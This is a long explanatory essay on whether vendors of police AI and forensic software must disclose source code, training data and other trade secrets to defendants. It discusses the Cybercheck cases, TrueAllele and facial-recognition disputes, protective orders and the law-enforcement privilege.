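# Source Code, Training Data and Trade Secrets in Police AI: Should Vendors Have to Disclose?

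## What is being kept secret, and who wants to see it?

Police forces, crime laboratories and prosecutors get much of their investigative software from private vendors. The programs compare faces, interpret mixed DNA samples, locate gunfire, forecast crime and draft reports. Vendors often treat the programs' inner workings as trade secrets. Whether the law should make vendors reveal those workings, and to whom, involves criminal procedure, intellectual property law and open-government law. Much of the case law comes from American courts.

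Prosecutors in Summit County, Ohio, charged Javion Rankin in 2021 with aggravated murder and other crimes. Two years later they gave the defence a report from Cybercheck, a program that builds a "cyber profile" of a person from email addresses, social media profiles and other traces on the web, then links the profile to a place. The report put Rankin's profile near the murder scene at about the time of the killing, according to Ohio's Ninth District Court of Appeals in *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* (2024). Rankin's lawyers asked for the software, its algorithms and the data behind the report's accuracy figures, and the trial judge ordered the State to produce them. The State replied that it did not have the algorithms and could not get them. Cybercheck's creator, Adam Mosher, had refused to provide the method because it was proprietary, according to a court filing described in a 2024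 NBC News article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The judge then barred the report from the trial. The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024 because the judge had tried to reproduce Cybercheck's results with Google searches, and judges may not investigate the facts of a case for themselves. It sent the case back for the judge to decide again. The appeals court did not rule on whether Rankin was entitled to the algorithms, because the State had never appealed the order to produce them.

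### The tools

By 2023, nearly 300 agencies had used Cybercheck, a little-known product, in nearly 8,000 cases, according to figures from New York prosecutors that NBC News found in a court decision. But most disputes about secrecy concern more familiar kinds of software.

In a facial recognition search, an officer submits a probe, which is a photograph of an unknown person, and the software compares it with a database of photographs of known people. It returns a list of candidates, typically with a score for each, as Lesley (2026) explains in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for a ban on the technology. The scores measure how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person, and police can set the minimum score low enough that the list always fills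 up.

Probabilistic genotyping deals with DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for an analyst to separate by eye. Several people's DNA may overlap in one sample, fragments may be missing, and stray fragments may have come from contamination. The software models these effects and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | the suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence | the suspect did not contribute)

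A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on everything else in the case, so they may not be a thousand to one. The two are easy to confuse. Even *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a leading decision on access to such software by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes the ratio as comparing the probabilities that one person or another was the contributor.

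Gunshot detection systems use networks of microphones. Software compares when a bang reaches each microphone, works out where the sound came from, and classifies it as gunfire or something else, sometimes with a human reviewer. Crime forecasting programs use past crime records to rank places, or people, by expected risk. The newest of these products use a language model to turn audio from an officer's body camera into the first draft of a police report, which the officer then edits.

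Police departments keep adopting more AI tools. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 agencies are in the early stages of adopting Longeye, an AI tool for analysing case material.

### What there is to disclose

Defendants need to know that police used a tool before they can ask how it works. Lesley reports that officers sometimes write only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means", so a defendant may not know that police ran a face search.

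Defendants who know that police used AI in their case tend to ask for much more than the algorithm. New Jersey police charged Francisco Arteaga with robbery after a face search. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that his lawyer asked for the software's name and manufacturer, its error rates, its source code and the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search. The New Jersey Supreme Court listed all thirteen items of the request in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), where it decided how much of the same information a later defendant could have. Such requests range from facts a vendor might advertise to material it guards closely.

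The tool's name and version are the least sensitive information. An expert can use them to look up published results, such as tests of face recognition algorithms by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version matters because a vendor may change a program substantially between releases. The expert cannot learn from any of this what happened in the particular case.

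The defence needs the case records for that: what the operator entered, which settings the operator chose, and what the software returned. In a face search, the records include the original probe image, any edited copies, the list of candidates with their scores, and the analyst's notes. They can show that someone retouched the photograph or that the software ranked other people above the defendant, but not how often the tool goes wrong in general. Sometimes there is little to hand over. Defence lawyers in another Akron murder case said in a filing that Cybercheck does not preserve the data it uses to build its profiles, and Mosher testified that the program processes data and does not collect it.

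A validation study measures a tool's general accuracy. Testers run the tool on samples whose true answers they already know and count the errors. How useful the result is in court depends on who ran the study and whether its samples resemble the evidence in the case. A low error rate on sharp, front-facing portraits is weak evidence that the tool will be accurate on a blurred frame from a shop camera. Reading the document itself also helps. Mosher testified in one Akron case that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed Cybercheck. The 47-page paper he later produced appeared to be an instruction document and named no reviewers, according to NBC News. A university spokesman said the research done under the university's contract with the company had never been peer-reviewed.

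An executable is the finished program, which an expert can run without seeing the source code. The expert can feed it samples of known origin, change one input at a time and see how the output changes. The expert can also test conditions that the vendor's own studies left out. But these tests cover only the inputs the expert tries, so they may miss a fault that appears under a rare combination of circumstances.

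Source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, lets an expert check whether the software works as described in published material. In its 2016 review of forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology separated the question of whether a DNA program's method is scientifically valid from the question of whether the software carries it out correctly. Source code mainly helps answer the second. Experts usually also want the development records, including bug reports, change logs and the original requirements, because they cannot always tell from the code alone what the programmers intended.

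A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from examples, and what it has learned is stored in its model weights, not its source code. The weights may be millions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. An expert who has both the weights and the code can run the system at will and examine how it processes a given face, and a competitor with the same files could run a copy of the product. DNA programs of the kind at issue in *Pickett* rely mainly on equations their designers wrote, so they may have no comparable weights to request.

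Training data are the examples a system learned from. They can show whose faces were included and who is scarcely represented, though a gap in the data does not prove an error on a particular photograph. Arteaga's expert called the training data critical to judging how reliable the output was. Unlike code, training data are sensitive because they may contain images or records of people who have nothing to do with the case. Vendors do not always describe them even in outline. WIRED asked Global Intelligence, the Canadian company behind Cybercheck, who had designed its algorithms and what data had trained them, and got no answer.

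The order is approximate, because one vendor may guard its weights more closely than its training data, and another may have trained its system on pictures that anyone can download.

### Who might see it

A defence expert works for one client and looks for faults that could matter in one case. A judge can examine disputed material in private (in-camera review), but few judges have the training to evaluate software, and Rankin's case shows what can go wrong when one tries. An independent auditor, who neither makes nor uses the tool, can look for errors across many cases. A regulator could do the same and, if a legislature gave it the power, order a vendor to fix or withdraw a product. The public includes residents, journalists, academic researchers and the vendor's competitors.

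Members of the public may want things that have nothing to do with code. William Freeman asked the police in Boulder, Colorado, for the images their licence-plate cameras had taken of his vehicle. He was in effect asking for case records, though he was not a defendant in any case. The police refused, and he sued. In November 2026 a Boulder County District Court judge let the claim go forward, taking his allegations as true at that stage (*Freeman v. Redfearn*, 2026).

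Disclosure therefore always involves both an item and a recipient. The table lists some combinations and what would follow from each. A protective order, mentioned in the second column, is a court order that lets named people see material and restricts what they may do with it.

| Item | Defence expert under a protective order | Auditor or regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Can look up published tests | Can check that police run a tested version | Residents learn what their police use |
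| Case records | Can retrace the search or analysis | Can sample many cases for mistakes | May expose suspects and bystanders |
| Source code | Can look for faults that affect this case; the secret survives | Can look for faults that affect every case; the secret survives if the reader must keep it | Anyone can look for faults, and the secret ends |
| Training data | Can check for gaps relevant to this defendant | Can compare gaps across groups | May expose the people in the data |

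Saying that vendors "should disclose" leaves open what should be disclosed and to whom. For example, it is consistent to want every police department to publish the names of its tools, to want defence experts to read source code, and to oppose putting that code on the internet.

### What makes something a trade secret

Federal law defines "trade secret" broadly. The U.S. Code (2021) covers business, scientific and technical information of all kinds, expressly including "programs, or codes". The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, breaks the definition into three requirements: the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, it has economic value because it is secret, and other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Unpublished source code will often qualify, but a product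 name that the vendor advertises will not.

Owning a trade secret gives a company rights against people who steal or misuse it, but does not automatically excuse the company from giving evidence. To withhold the secret from a court case, the company relies on a trade-secret privilege, a rule of evidence that usually has exceptions. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise this privilege at all, but says most trial courts, legislatures and scholars take the opposite view. Lesley, drawing on Wexler's research, reports that between 2013 and 2018 courts in at least five states refused access to information about algorithms on trade-secret grounds.

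A secret shown to one person under a protective order keeps its legal protection because it still meets the definition of a trade secret. The code does not become generally known when the one expert who sees it may not pass it on or use it for anything but the case, and the owner's insistence on the order counts as a reasonable measure to keep it secret. Companies that sue one another over software rely on such orders when their experts examine each other's code, though Zeidman (2026), an expert witness, complains in *Outdated Protective Orders are Impeding Software Code Analysis* that some litigants exploit obsolete terms in them.

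Judges were deciding who could see trade secrets long before software existed. In *E. I. Du Pont De Nemours Powder Co. v. Masland* (1917), a U.S. Supreme Court case about manufacturing processes, the trial court had let the defendant discuss the alleged secrets with his lawyers but not with outside experts. He could return to the court if he needed to consult an expert.

Rightful publication, by contrast, ends the owner's trade secret right from then on, as a federal appeals court held in *Sandlin v. Johnson* (1944). A vendor that publishes its code can still rely on copyright, and perhaps on patents, but it cannot call the code a trade secret again. In one instance mentioned in *Pickett*, a federal judge unsealed the source code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had developed, so anyone could read it.

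### Discovery and admissibility

A defendant may ask for these things at two points before a jury hears the case. In pretrial discovery, each side obtains information from the other, though in a criminal case most of it goes from the prosecution to the defence. Ohio's rule covers material in the State's possession or "reasonably available to" it. That wording matters when a vendor holds the code and the prosecutor has only a report. If the State does not comply, an Ohio judge may order an inspection, postpone the trial or exclude the evidence, but must choose the least severe measure that serves the rule's purpose. A defendant can also seek a subpoena, a court order addressed to the vendor, which the vendor may ask the judge to cancel.

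At an admissibility hearing, a judge decides whether scientific evidence is sound enough to put before a jury. Some states apply the *Frye* test, under which the judge asks whether the method has gained general acceptance in its scientific field. Federal courts and many states apply *Daubert*, under which the judge considers whether the reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case, and general acceptance is only one consideration. The defence may also seek disclosure during an admissibility hearing. In *Pickett*, the co-founder of the company behind the DNA program TrueAllele testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing, and the defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him.

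Judges have ruled against Cybercheck on both admissibility and discovery. A New York judge excluded its results in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or well accepted. The order in Rankin's case, which the Ohio appeals court later reversed, was a penalty for failing to produce material in discovery. Face searches seldom reach an admissibility hearing, because prosecutors usually treat the result as a lead and rely on other evidence at trial. A defendant who wants to examine the search then has to get the details through discovery.

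## Why do vendors and police say the methods should stay secret?

Vendors say that they need secrecy to fund their software, that a leak could ruin them, that they cannot answer every defendant who asks, and that defendants can challenge a tool without seeing its inner workings. Police and prosecutors often repeat these arguments on the vendors' behalf, and add that offenders who know how a tool works may learn to avoid it. American courts handle that concern under a separate rule, the law-enforcement privilege, so a judge can reject the vendor's claim and still accept the government's.

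### Paying for the software

A company that builds a DNA program pays scientists and programmers for years to write and test it, and must also persuade crime laboratories to trust it. A rival with a copy of the code could skip much of that work and charge less. Companies that expect this will invest less, and courts will have fewer tools for interpreting difficult samples. Supporters of the trade-secret privilege say that trials would be less accurate as a result, as Pamela Samuelson explains in a 2017 discussion of Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews. This would harm some innocent suspects, because the same software can help to rule people out.

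Other kinds of intellectual property may not replace trade secret protection. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method behind it. A patent can cover a method, but data-driven forensic tools have become harder to patent since the US Supreme Court's *Alice* decision of 2014, according to Written Description, a law blog that summarised Wexler's article in 2017.

Judges have found the incentive argument persuasive. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), the Pennsylvania Superior Court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program later at issue in *Pickett*. The court reasoned that nobody could market the program if it were available for free. But showing the code to one expert under a protective order does not make the program available for free.

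Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) argue in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* that a rival would gain little even if it learned something from a court-ordered disclosure. They studied the market for DNA software through judicial opinions, company websites and the founders' writings. Laboratories want programs whose results courts will admit, and each ruling that admits a program makes the next one easier to win. Established programs would therefore keep their lead over a newcomer that copied their code, because the newcomer would lack those rulings.

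This reply fits DNA software better than some other police tools. Face recognition results seldom reach an admissibility hearing, so a vendor does not build up favourable rulings that protect it from imitators. The vendor may also sell to airports, banks and phone makers, where a stolen model would be valuable regardless of how courts viewed it. Siems and colleagues put products made mainly for private customers in a separate category for this sort of reason.

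Critics also doubt that secrecy encourages the right kind of innovation. Police and crime laboratories choose software on the public's behalf, but they are rewarded directly for solving crimes and convicting people, and only indirectly for avoiding wrongful arrests. A vendor competing for those customers may have more to gain from a program that produces an answer than from one that often reports that the sample is too poor. Defence experts and judges are supposed to correct for this, but to do so they need to know how the program works or have good validation studies. Vendors often withhold the details from laboratories and prosecutors too.

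Wexler expects openness to produce more innovation, because companies could no longer overprotect their programs with broad secrecy claims. She points to other ways to fund the work, such as prizes and government grants, which the legal scholar Natalie Ram had proposed. She also notes that secrecy has not produced a well-tested field so far. In 2009, the National Academy of Sciences complained of a "dearth" of peer-reviewed studies establishing that many forensic methods were valid.

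Judges have issued so few disclosure orders that it is hard to check the prediction that such orders would drive vendors out of the market. Siems and colleagues found that defendants had been challenging the secrecy of DNA software for seven or eight years with little success. Their own forecast is based on the structure of the market rather than on how many companies stayed or left after an order. Duke Law, in *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), found no evidence that AI's performance or efficiency depends on keeping its operation secret, but that finding doesn't address who would pay to build the tools. The lack of evidence counts mainly against the vendors, because they are asking for an exception to the ordinary duty to give evidence.

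### The risk of a leak

An expert who has spent a month reading a company's code cannot forget it. Few people are qualified to evaluate DNA software, and some of them may write competing programs or advise companies that do. Even an honest expert might reuse an idea without noticing, or carelessly lose a laptop containing the code. A leak cannot be undone, and a company that sues the expert is unlikely to recover the value of its lost market.

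Mosher, Cybercheck's creator, took this position in the murder case against two brothers from Summit County. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *State v. Carr* (2024), he testified that he would not "blindly send" the material to the defence, even under a protective order. In another case he had offered to meet the defendant's experts in person for several days and show them how the algorithms worked.

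Wexler answers that criminal defendants and their lawyers seldom compete with the vendor. Trade-secret privilege makes more sense in civil cases, where the person asking for the secret may be a business rival who would profit from it. Yet even business rivals routinely get access under protective orders, and it would be odd if courts refused the same terms to a person facing prison.

Her point about competitors does not fully answer the vendors, because they usually fear the expert. But a judge can deal with that by refusing access to an expert who works for a rival, or by barring the expert from such work for some time afterwards. A vendor that can name a conflict has a good objection to that expert, but not to all experts.

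Wexler also argues that the privilege gives trade secrets more protection than they get elsewhere in the law. An owner who sues over a trade secret normally has to show that somebody took it or is threatening to. Some states make an exception under a controversial doctrine called inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge forbid conduct that might lead to a leak, even without direct evidence of a threat. The typical case is an employee leaving for a competitor. According to Written Description, Wexler thinks the privilege is even broader, because courts uphold it without looking at the circumstances of each case.

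Siems and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the purpose of trade-secret law, which is partly to stop companies from spying on one another and from wasting money on defences against spies. An expert who reads code under a court order is not spying, and the order gives competitors no new incentive to steal.

### A privilege with a short history

Wexler searched the archives and found that the trade secret privilege was much newer than lawyers assumed, at least in criminal cases, though vendors often treat it as settled law. Samuelson's review sets out the chronology.

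Courts at first recognised no privilege for trade secrets, because they thought that finding the truth mattered more than protecting a witness's business. When they began to excuse witnesses, they did so to protect them from incriminating themselves or being sued. In the early twentieth century Judge Learned Hand opposed a privilege for the secrets themselves in civil courts, while John Wigmore, who wrote the leading treatise on evidence, supported one. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, was also divided when it wrote a model code of evidence. It eventually supported the privilege, perhaps partly because technology companies had lobbied for it, but only for civil cases.

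In 1991, California became the first state to extend the trade secret privilege to criminal cases. Legislators wanted to stop secrets from reaching the public during a trial, not to limit what defendants could learn about the evidence against them. No appeals court used the privilege to limit defendants in that way until 2015. Martell Chubbs's lawyer had persuaded a trial judge to order the developer of a forensic program to hand over its source code, and the developer refused. The California appeals court overturned the order because the defence had not met the high standard that the court thought the privilege required. Courts in several other states have since followed the decision.

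The history does not settle whether the privilege is a good idea. Private companies did not sell forensic software in Wigmore's day, so we would not expect to find old cases about it. It matters more that California's legislators had a different purpose, because a protective order can keep a secret from the public without keeping it from the defence.

The privilege's history also affects who could abolish it, and the two summaries of Wexler's article disagree on this point. Samuelson writes that the privilege is judge-made in most states, so judges could abandon it themselves. Written Description reports that two-thirds of states have written it into their rules of evidence. In those states a judge can read the rule narrowly, but only whoever makes the rules can abolish it.

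### The burden of answering

A vendor is not a party to the criminal case, but defence lawyers may want its code, its test results and its engineers' time, perhaps years after it sold the product to the police. A popular tool may be used in thousands of investigations, and requests like these can be a real burden on a small company. Mosher testified in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 searches with Cybercheck since 2017. At the hearing in the Carr brothers' case, he said he was confusing the defence's request with one from another case.

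Police chiefs have made the same complaint on their own behalf. The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) filed a brief in *State v. Miles*, a case in which detectives had run a face search on a picture from an Instagram account. The association warned that defendants would be "weaponizing discovery". It said smaller departments might lack the staff to answer broad requests and might have no right to hand over information that a vendor owned. It asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to allow access to proprietary information only when a defendant showed a particularized need, meaning a reason specific to the case.

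Wexler replies that criminal discovery is already narrow and that judges can turn down abusive requests. There also seem to be far fewer serious disputes than searches. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), an investigation of Cybercheck based on hundreds of pages of records and interviews, identified 13 cases in which prosecutors intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial. Wired did not claim to have found every case, but even ten times as many would be about 0.5% of the searches. Requiring vendors to produce code after every search would burden them much more than requiring it only when a defendant asks.

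A vendor could prepare one review copy of each version of its program and show it to experts in different cases, so much of the work would not need repeating. The records of each search have to be gathered separately, but the police usually have those. In *Miles*, the prosecution had already handed over the officer's report, the photograph used in the search and the list of candidates.

The complaint that police do not possess the vendor's information has more legal force, given the limits of discovery. But if it always succeeded, police could avoid disclosing how a method worked by buying it from a company instead of developing it themselves. The Ohio Court of Appeals noticed this problem in *Carr*, where the software, Cybercheck, was available only to law enforcement. The judges thought that a company acting as an instrument of the State might have to treat its software as available to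 the State. They did not need to decide the question and left it open.

### Whether defendants already have enough

Vendors and prosecutors also argue that defendants can properly challenge the evidence without the secret material. Published papers describe the general method, and validation studies give error rates. The defence can cross-examine the analyst, hire its own expert to criticise the studies, and, in a face recognition case, look through the list of candidates for somebody who resembles the offender more closely. They say source code may add little, and that a jury would not understand it.

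Prosecutors in *Miles* cited a brief from Michael King, a biometrics expert. Their *Letter in Lieu of Brief* (Hudson County Prosecutor's Office, 2025) quotes King as writing that face recognition source code "would not be particularly useful" because modern systems rely on neural networks that people cannot readily interpret. This is a good argument against fixating on source code, but it does not support as much secrecy as the prosecutors wanted. King was writing about two items on the defence's list, the source code and the system's facial measurements. His remark does not justify withholding error rates or performance tests, and test results matter more when nobody can interpret a system by reading its code.

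The prosecutors also said the accuracy of the search was irrelevant because they did not plan to mention it at trial. Several people who knew Miles, including his sister and a former girlfriend, had identified him from surveillance footage. Gary Wells, a psychologist who also filed a brief, answered that detectives would probably never have interviewed those witnesses if the software had returned somebody else. The prosecutors thought this undervalued their informant, who had told them about the suspect's nickname, Instagram account, address and girlfriend's car. They could have found him without the software. Wells's point would be harder to answer in a case with a weaker informant.

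Siems and colleagues point out that DNA software contains its designers' assumptions, and that laboratory analysts then supply further settings based on their own. A validation study that tests a few representative samples cannot establish that the program and its settings were right for an unusual mixture in a particular case. This does not show how often examining the code would reveal faults that testing misses, which is a separate, empirical question.

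Courts have sometimes admitted that secrecy makes the defence's work harder but still refused to order disclosure. In *People v. Lopez* (2015), a New York judge considered the claim that the DNA calculations would be easier to perform with the actual software. The judge answered only that the program was proprietary and that the court was not ordering its disclosure.

### What happened with Cybercheck

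The commercial arguments all depend on the product being worth protecting, and Cybercheck's customers were not always sure that it was. Its maker, Global Intelligence, charged as little as $309 a case for reports that, by its own account, drew on more than 700 algorithms. Mosher told a jury in 2022 that only one of about 2,900 searches for people's locations had been wrong.

Akron police used Cybercheck to investigate a shooting on 2 August 2020 that killed a 20-month-old boy, Tyree Halsell. They suspected Phillip Mendoza, but phone records from Sprint and location data from Google did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent, but the report was for 20 August, apparently because a police employee had mistyped the date. Global Intelligence later produced a second report with the correct date and everything else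 unchanged, including the wireless devices, the time of day and the accuracy figure. The company stood by both reports and told Wired that it was not uncommon for a person to turn up in the same place with the same device on another date.

Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, tried to find out how the program had reached its answer. He says experts who saw Cybercheck's code in a separate case found a couple of hundred lines for searching public websites, though Mosher had testified that there were about a million lines. Neither Mosher nor the company answered Wired's questions about this. Malarcik then asked for a *Daubert* hearing, and two days before it was due, prosecutors decided not to use Cybercheck. They also withdrew its reports in three other cases, against four men accused of murder. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was sentenced to at least 15 years, so the episode is evidence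 about the report's reliability but doesn't show that he was innocent.

Prosecutors elsewhere also dropped Cybercheck evidence or entire cases. In Midland County, Texas, Cybercheck had linked a murder suspect, Sergio Cerna, to a wireless printer near the place where deputies found the victim's body. Nobody could find the printer by the time of the *Daubert* hearing, and the prosecutor withdrew the evidence halfway through the hearing, before the defence had cross-examined Mosher. A jury convicted Cerna without it. In Boulder County, Colorado, a defence lawyer hired investigators to check Mosher's claim to have testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Canadian prosecutors told the court that he had not testified in one and that the other had never led to charges. The Colorado prosecutors dropped their case. Global Intelligence called the matter a misunderstanding.

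Some police customers had become dissatisfied with Cybercheck independently of defence lawyers. Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation signed a $30,000 trial contract in 2023 and submitted more than a dozen cases. Many produced no results, and an email provider told the bureau that one address in a Cybercheck report had never existed. The bureau decided not to renew the contract. An analyst in Mississippi wrote that the company had supplied "completely false" information about suspects in a child's disappearance. Investigators found the child by other means.

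Other customers were happier. Police in Aurora, Colorado, said Cybercheck had helped in two of five cases, although they had made no arrests as a result. The Summit County prosecutor's chief counsel said detectives had independently confirmed some of its findings in the cases that went to trial. In Illinois, it gave police a new lead on a girl whose mother was accused of abducting her. But the opacity hurt the police there, because the report came with no supporting evidence, so the sergeant in charge could not use the lead to get a search warrant.

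Mosher has testified that none of this matters, because any skilled investigator could reach the same results from public information. Rob Lee, of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, reviewed the reports with colleagues at Wired's request and disagreed. Lee said an investigator could learn that a phone had contacted a particular wireless network only by intercepting the signal or getting into the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

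Lawyers found most of these problems without the secret code, by comparing two dates, looking for a printer and checking a résumé. Defenders of trade secrets could cite this, and it suggests that case records may often be more useful to a defendant than source code. But the lawyers had to press for hearings and hire investigators to find the problems. In two earlier murder trials, the defence did not challenge the use of Cybercheck. Juries convicted both men, and the appeals court upheld the convictions in *State v. Mahdi* (2023) and *State v. Black* (2024).

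It would be unfair to judge the makers of DNA software by Cybercheck, which is only one product. But Mosher gave the same reason for withholding his method as they give for withholding theirs. This is a problem for the secrecy argument because a judge who hears only that a program is proprietary can't tell which kind of vendor is making the claim.

The courts have not settled Cybercheck's legal status in Ohio. In September 2024 the appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision to exclude its reports in the Carr case, because the judge had given the State only 48 hours to produce the material and had not tried a milder remedy, such as a postponement or a subpoena to Mosher. The appeals court did not find that the software worked. A month later Wired reported that Cybercheck's use in the state had faded, and that the Summit County Sheriff's Office was investigating whether Mosher had lied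 under oath.

### Evasion and the law-enforcement privilege

The government's own argument for secrecy is that police methods can stop working when everybody knows about them. A gunman who knew where a city had placed its microphones might choose a poorly covered street. A burglar who could run the police's crime forecasts might work out where patrols would go next. Other details would be much less useful to an offender. For example, knowing the equations inside a DNA program does not help anybody leave less DNA behind.

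Some of the replies to the vendors do not address the police's concern about evasion. Defendants are seldom the vendors' competitors, but they and their associates are the people from whom police want to keep the methods secret. Prizes or grants would not help either, because a publicly funded method would be just as easy to evade once disclosed.

Wexler (2025), in *Law Enforcement Privilege*, accepts that the concern is serious. The law enforcement privilege covers methods that would stop working if they were widely known. It is qualified, so a judge first decides whether it applies and then weighs the government's interest in secrecy against the defendant's need for the information. Wexler counted more than 1,100 federal opinions citing it in the past forty years, and thinks it has concealed police conduct in many other disputes that never led to a written opinion.

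Wexler objects to how judges decide whether the privilege applies. They ask whether disclosure would make the method less effective, which is the harm the privilege is meant to prevent. Almost any method would become less effective if offenders knew more about it, so this test excludes very little. Judges also usually have to rely on the police for the answer. In practice, she says, the main limit on the privilege is whether police can keep a method secret while using it in the field.

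Wexler's leading example of abuse is the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone mast to collect information from nearby phones. American police kept Stingrays secret for more than a decade while using the evidence they produced. Officers routinely used them without a warrant, left them out of warrant applications and sometimes lied about them in court. Purchase contracts required departments to withhold technical details even if a court ordered disclosure. Wexler argues that such a promise should be worthless under contract law, and that the privilege gave it force. Some prosecutors dropped cases rather than obey orders to explain the technology. A defendant representing himself exposed the practice after years of research in prison.

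The dropped cases are a drawback of ordering disclosure, because some of those defendants may have been guilty. They also show that the government sometimes cared more about keeping the methods secret than about winning a conviction.

Wexler would have judges ask instead how much disclosure in this case would add to the existing risk of a leak. A judge would look at who the police let see the information before the dispute began, and on what conditions. If a department let a vendor demonstrate a tool to hundreds of visitors at a trade fair, it can hardly claim that disclosure to one expert bound by a court order would put the tool at risk. The department can describe this earlier access in open court without revealing how the tool works, and a judge can check that account more easily than a prediction about what criminals might do.

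Even if the police had been careful, Wexler would have the judge order disclosure by default whenever a protective order could match or exceed their precautions. This second step would probably have mattered more for the Stingray, because police had guarded it closely and might have passed the first. A judge could still have imposed equally strict conditions on a defence expert, who could then have questioned the evidence for the defendant.

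The test does give departments a reason to put more restrictions on their tools in advance, so that later claims of privilege look stronger. It is also hard to apply to software whose inner workings the vendor hides even from the police. A department cannot have protected information it never had, and if it relies on the vendor's precautions instead, its claim starts to look like a commercial trade secret claim.

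## Does a fair trial require access to the method, and what have courts decided?

Judges can order vendors or police to disclose trade secrets and police methods when a defendant needs them enough. Defendants usually base that need on the right to a fair trial. The US Constitution entitles them to a meaningful opportunity to present a complete defence, and the Sixth Amendment lets them confront the witnesses against them, mainly by cross-examination. Prosecutors must also hand over evidence that favours the accused. The US Supreme Court established this duty in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later extended it to evidence that could discredit a prosecution witness.

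The argument from these rights to disclosure has four steps:

1. An accused person may present a complete defence and test the evidence against them.
2. What police software produces is evidence.
3. Nobody can properly test that evidence without access to the method behind it.
4. The State therefore owes the accused access to the method.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Prosecutors dispute the second in face recognition cases, where they call the search result a lead and keep it out of the trial. Most of the argument is about the third, and much of it has concerned TrueAllele, a DNA program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics.

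### Can the defence test a program without its code?

Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics, has said in court declarations that the company publishes TrueAllele's mathematical model, answers questions from opposing experts and lets people try the program online. In one California case, the company offered to run extra tests on a limited set of the defence's own data, but would not supply a working copy of the program, which cost $60,000. A defence expert can use this kind of access to learn a good deal about what the program is supposed to do.

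But a miscode, a fault that makes software depart from its intended method, will not appear in a journal article about the mathematics.

Likelihood ratios are also hard to check. An engineer can compare a breathalyser's reading with a blood test, but a DNA mixture has no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's answer, as the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, pointed out in *Pickett*. Scientists can mix DNA from known people and test whether the program usually gives high ratios to those who contributed and low ratios to those who did not, but they cannot check the figure for a single crime-scene sample this way. If a program reports ten million where sounder assumptions would have given ten thousand, both figures would link the same person to the sample, but the first would overstate the strength of the evidence a thousand times.

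Prosecutors in *Pickett* replied that guidelines from a working group of forensic DNA scientists call for testing the software but do not require anyone to read its code. If testing reliably finds the faults that matter, the third step does not justify disclosing the source code, though it would still support giving the defence a working copy of the software and the test results.

### Early refusals in California and Wisconsin

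Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Martell Chubbs in 2012 with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach in 1977. A laboratory had compared his DNA with a preserved slide and found a match that would occur in about one in 10,000 African Americans. Prosecutors then sent the slide to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times likelier than a chance match with an unrelated Black person, according to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*. The two figures are different kinds of statistic, but they differ enormously, and Chubbs's lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him. She wanted the source code so that her expert could identify the program's assumptions.

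The trial judge thought the code was not needed for an admissibility hearing but was needed to cross-examine Perlin. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court. When prosecutors refused to hand it over, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

The California Court of Appeal vacated the disclosure order, applying a test from a civil case involving the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone. A defendant must make a particularized showing that the secret is relevant and necessary to the defence, and it must be reasonable to conclude that a fair result depends on it. Showing that the secret would be useful is not enough. Chubbs's DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, had declared that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the analysis, but he had not explained what he would do with it. The judges also doubted that Chubbs's lawyer needed the code, because she had TrueAllele's patents, its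 manuals and many published articles, and evidently understood the method.

The judges rejected the confrontation argument for a different reason. Under California precedent, the right to confront witnesses applies at trial and does not entitle a defendant to privileged material before trial. But a lawyer who first saw the program's 170,000 lines of code on the day of cross-examination could do very little with them.

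Chubbs had also argued that California's special rules for criminal cases let the owner of a trade secret ask only for a protective order or a closed courtroom. His reading fits the purpose that Wexler later found in the legislative history. The judges thought it made no sense, because owners would have to reveal secrets that had nothing to do with the defence. That is a fair objection to disclosure on demand, but a judge could prevent such disclosures by requiring the material to be relevant, without also requiring it to be necessary.

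The court did not certify *Chubbs* for publication, so California's rules generally bar judges and lawyers there from citing it, but courts in other states followed it.

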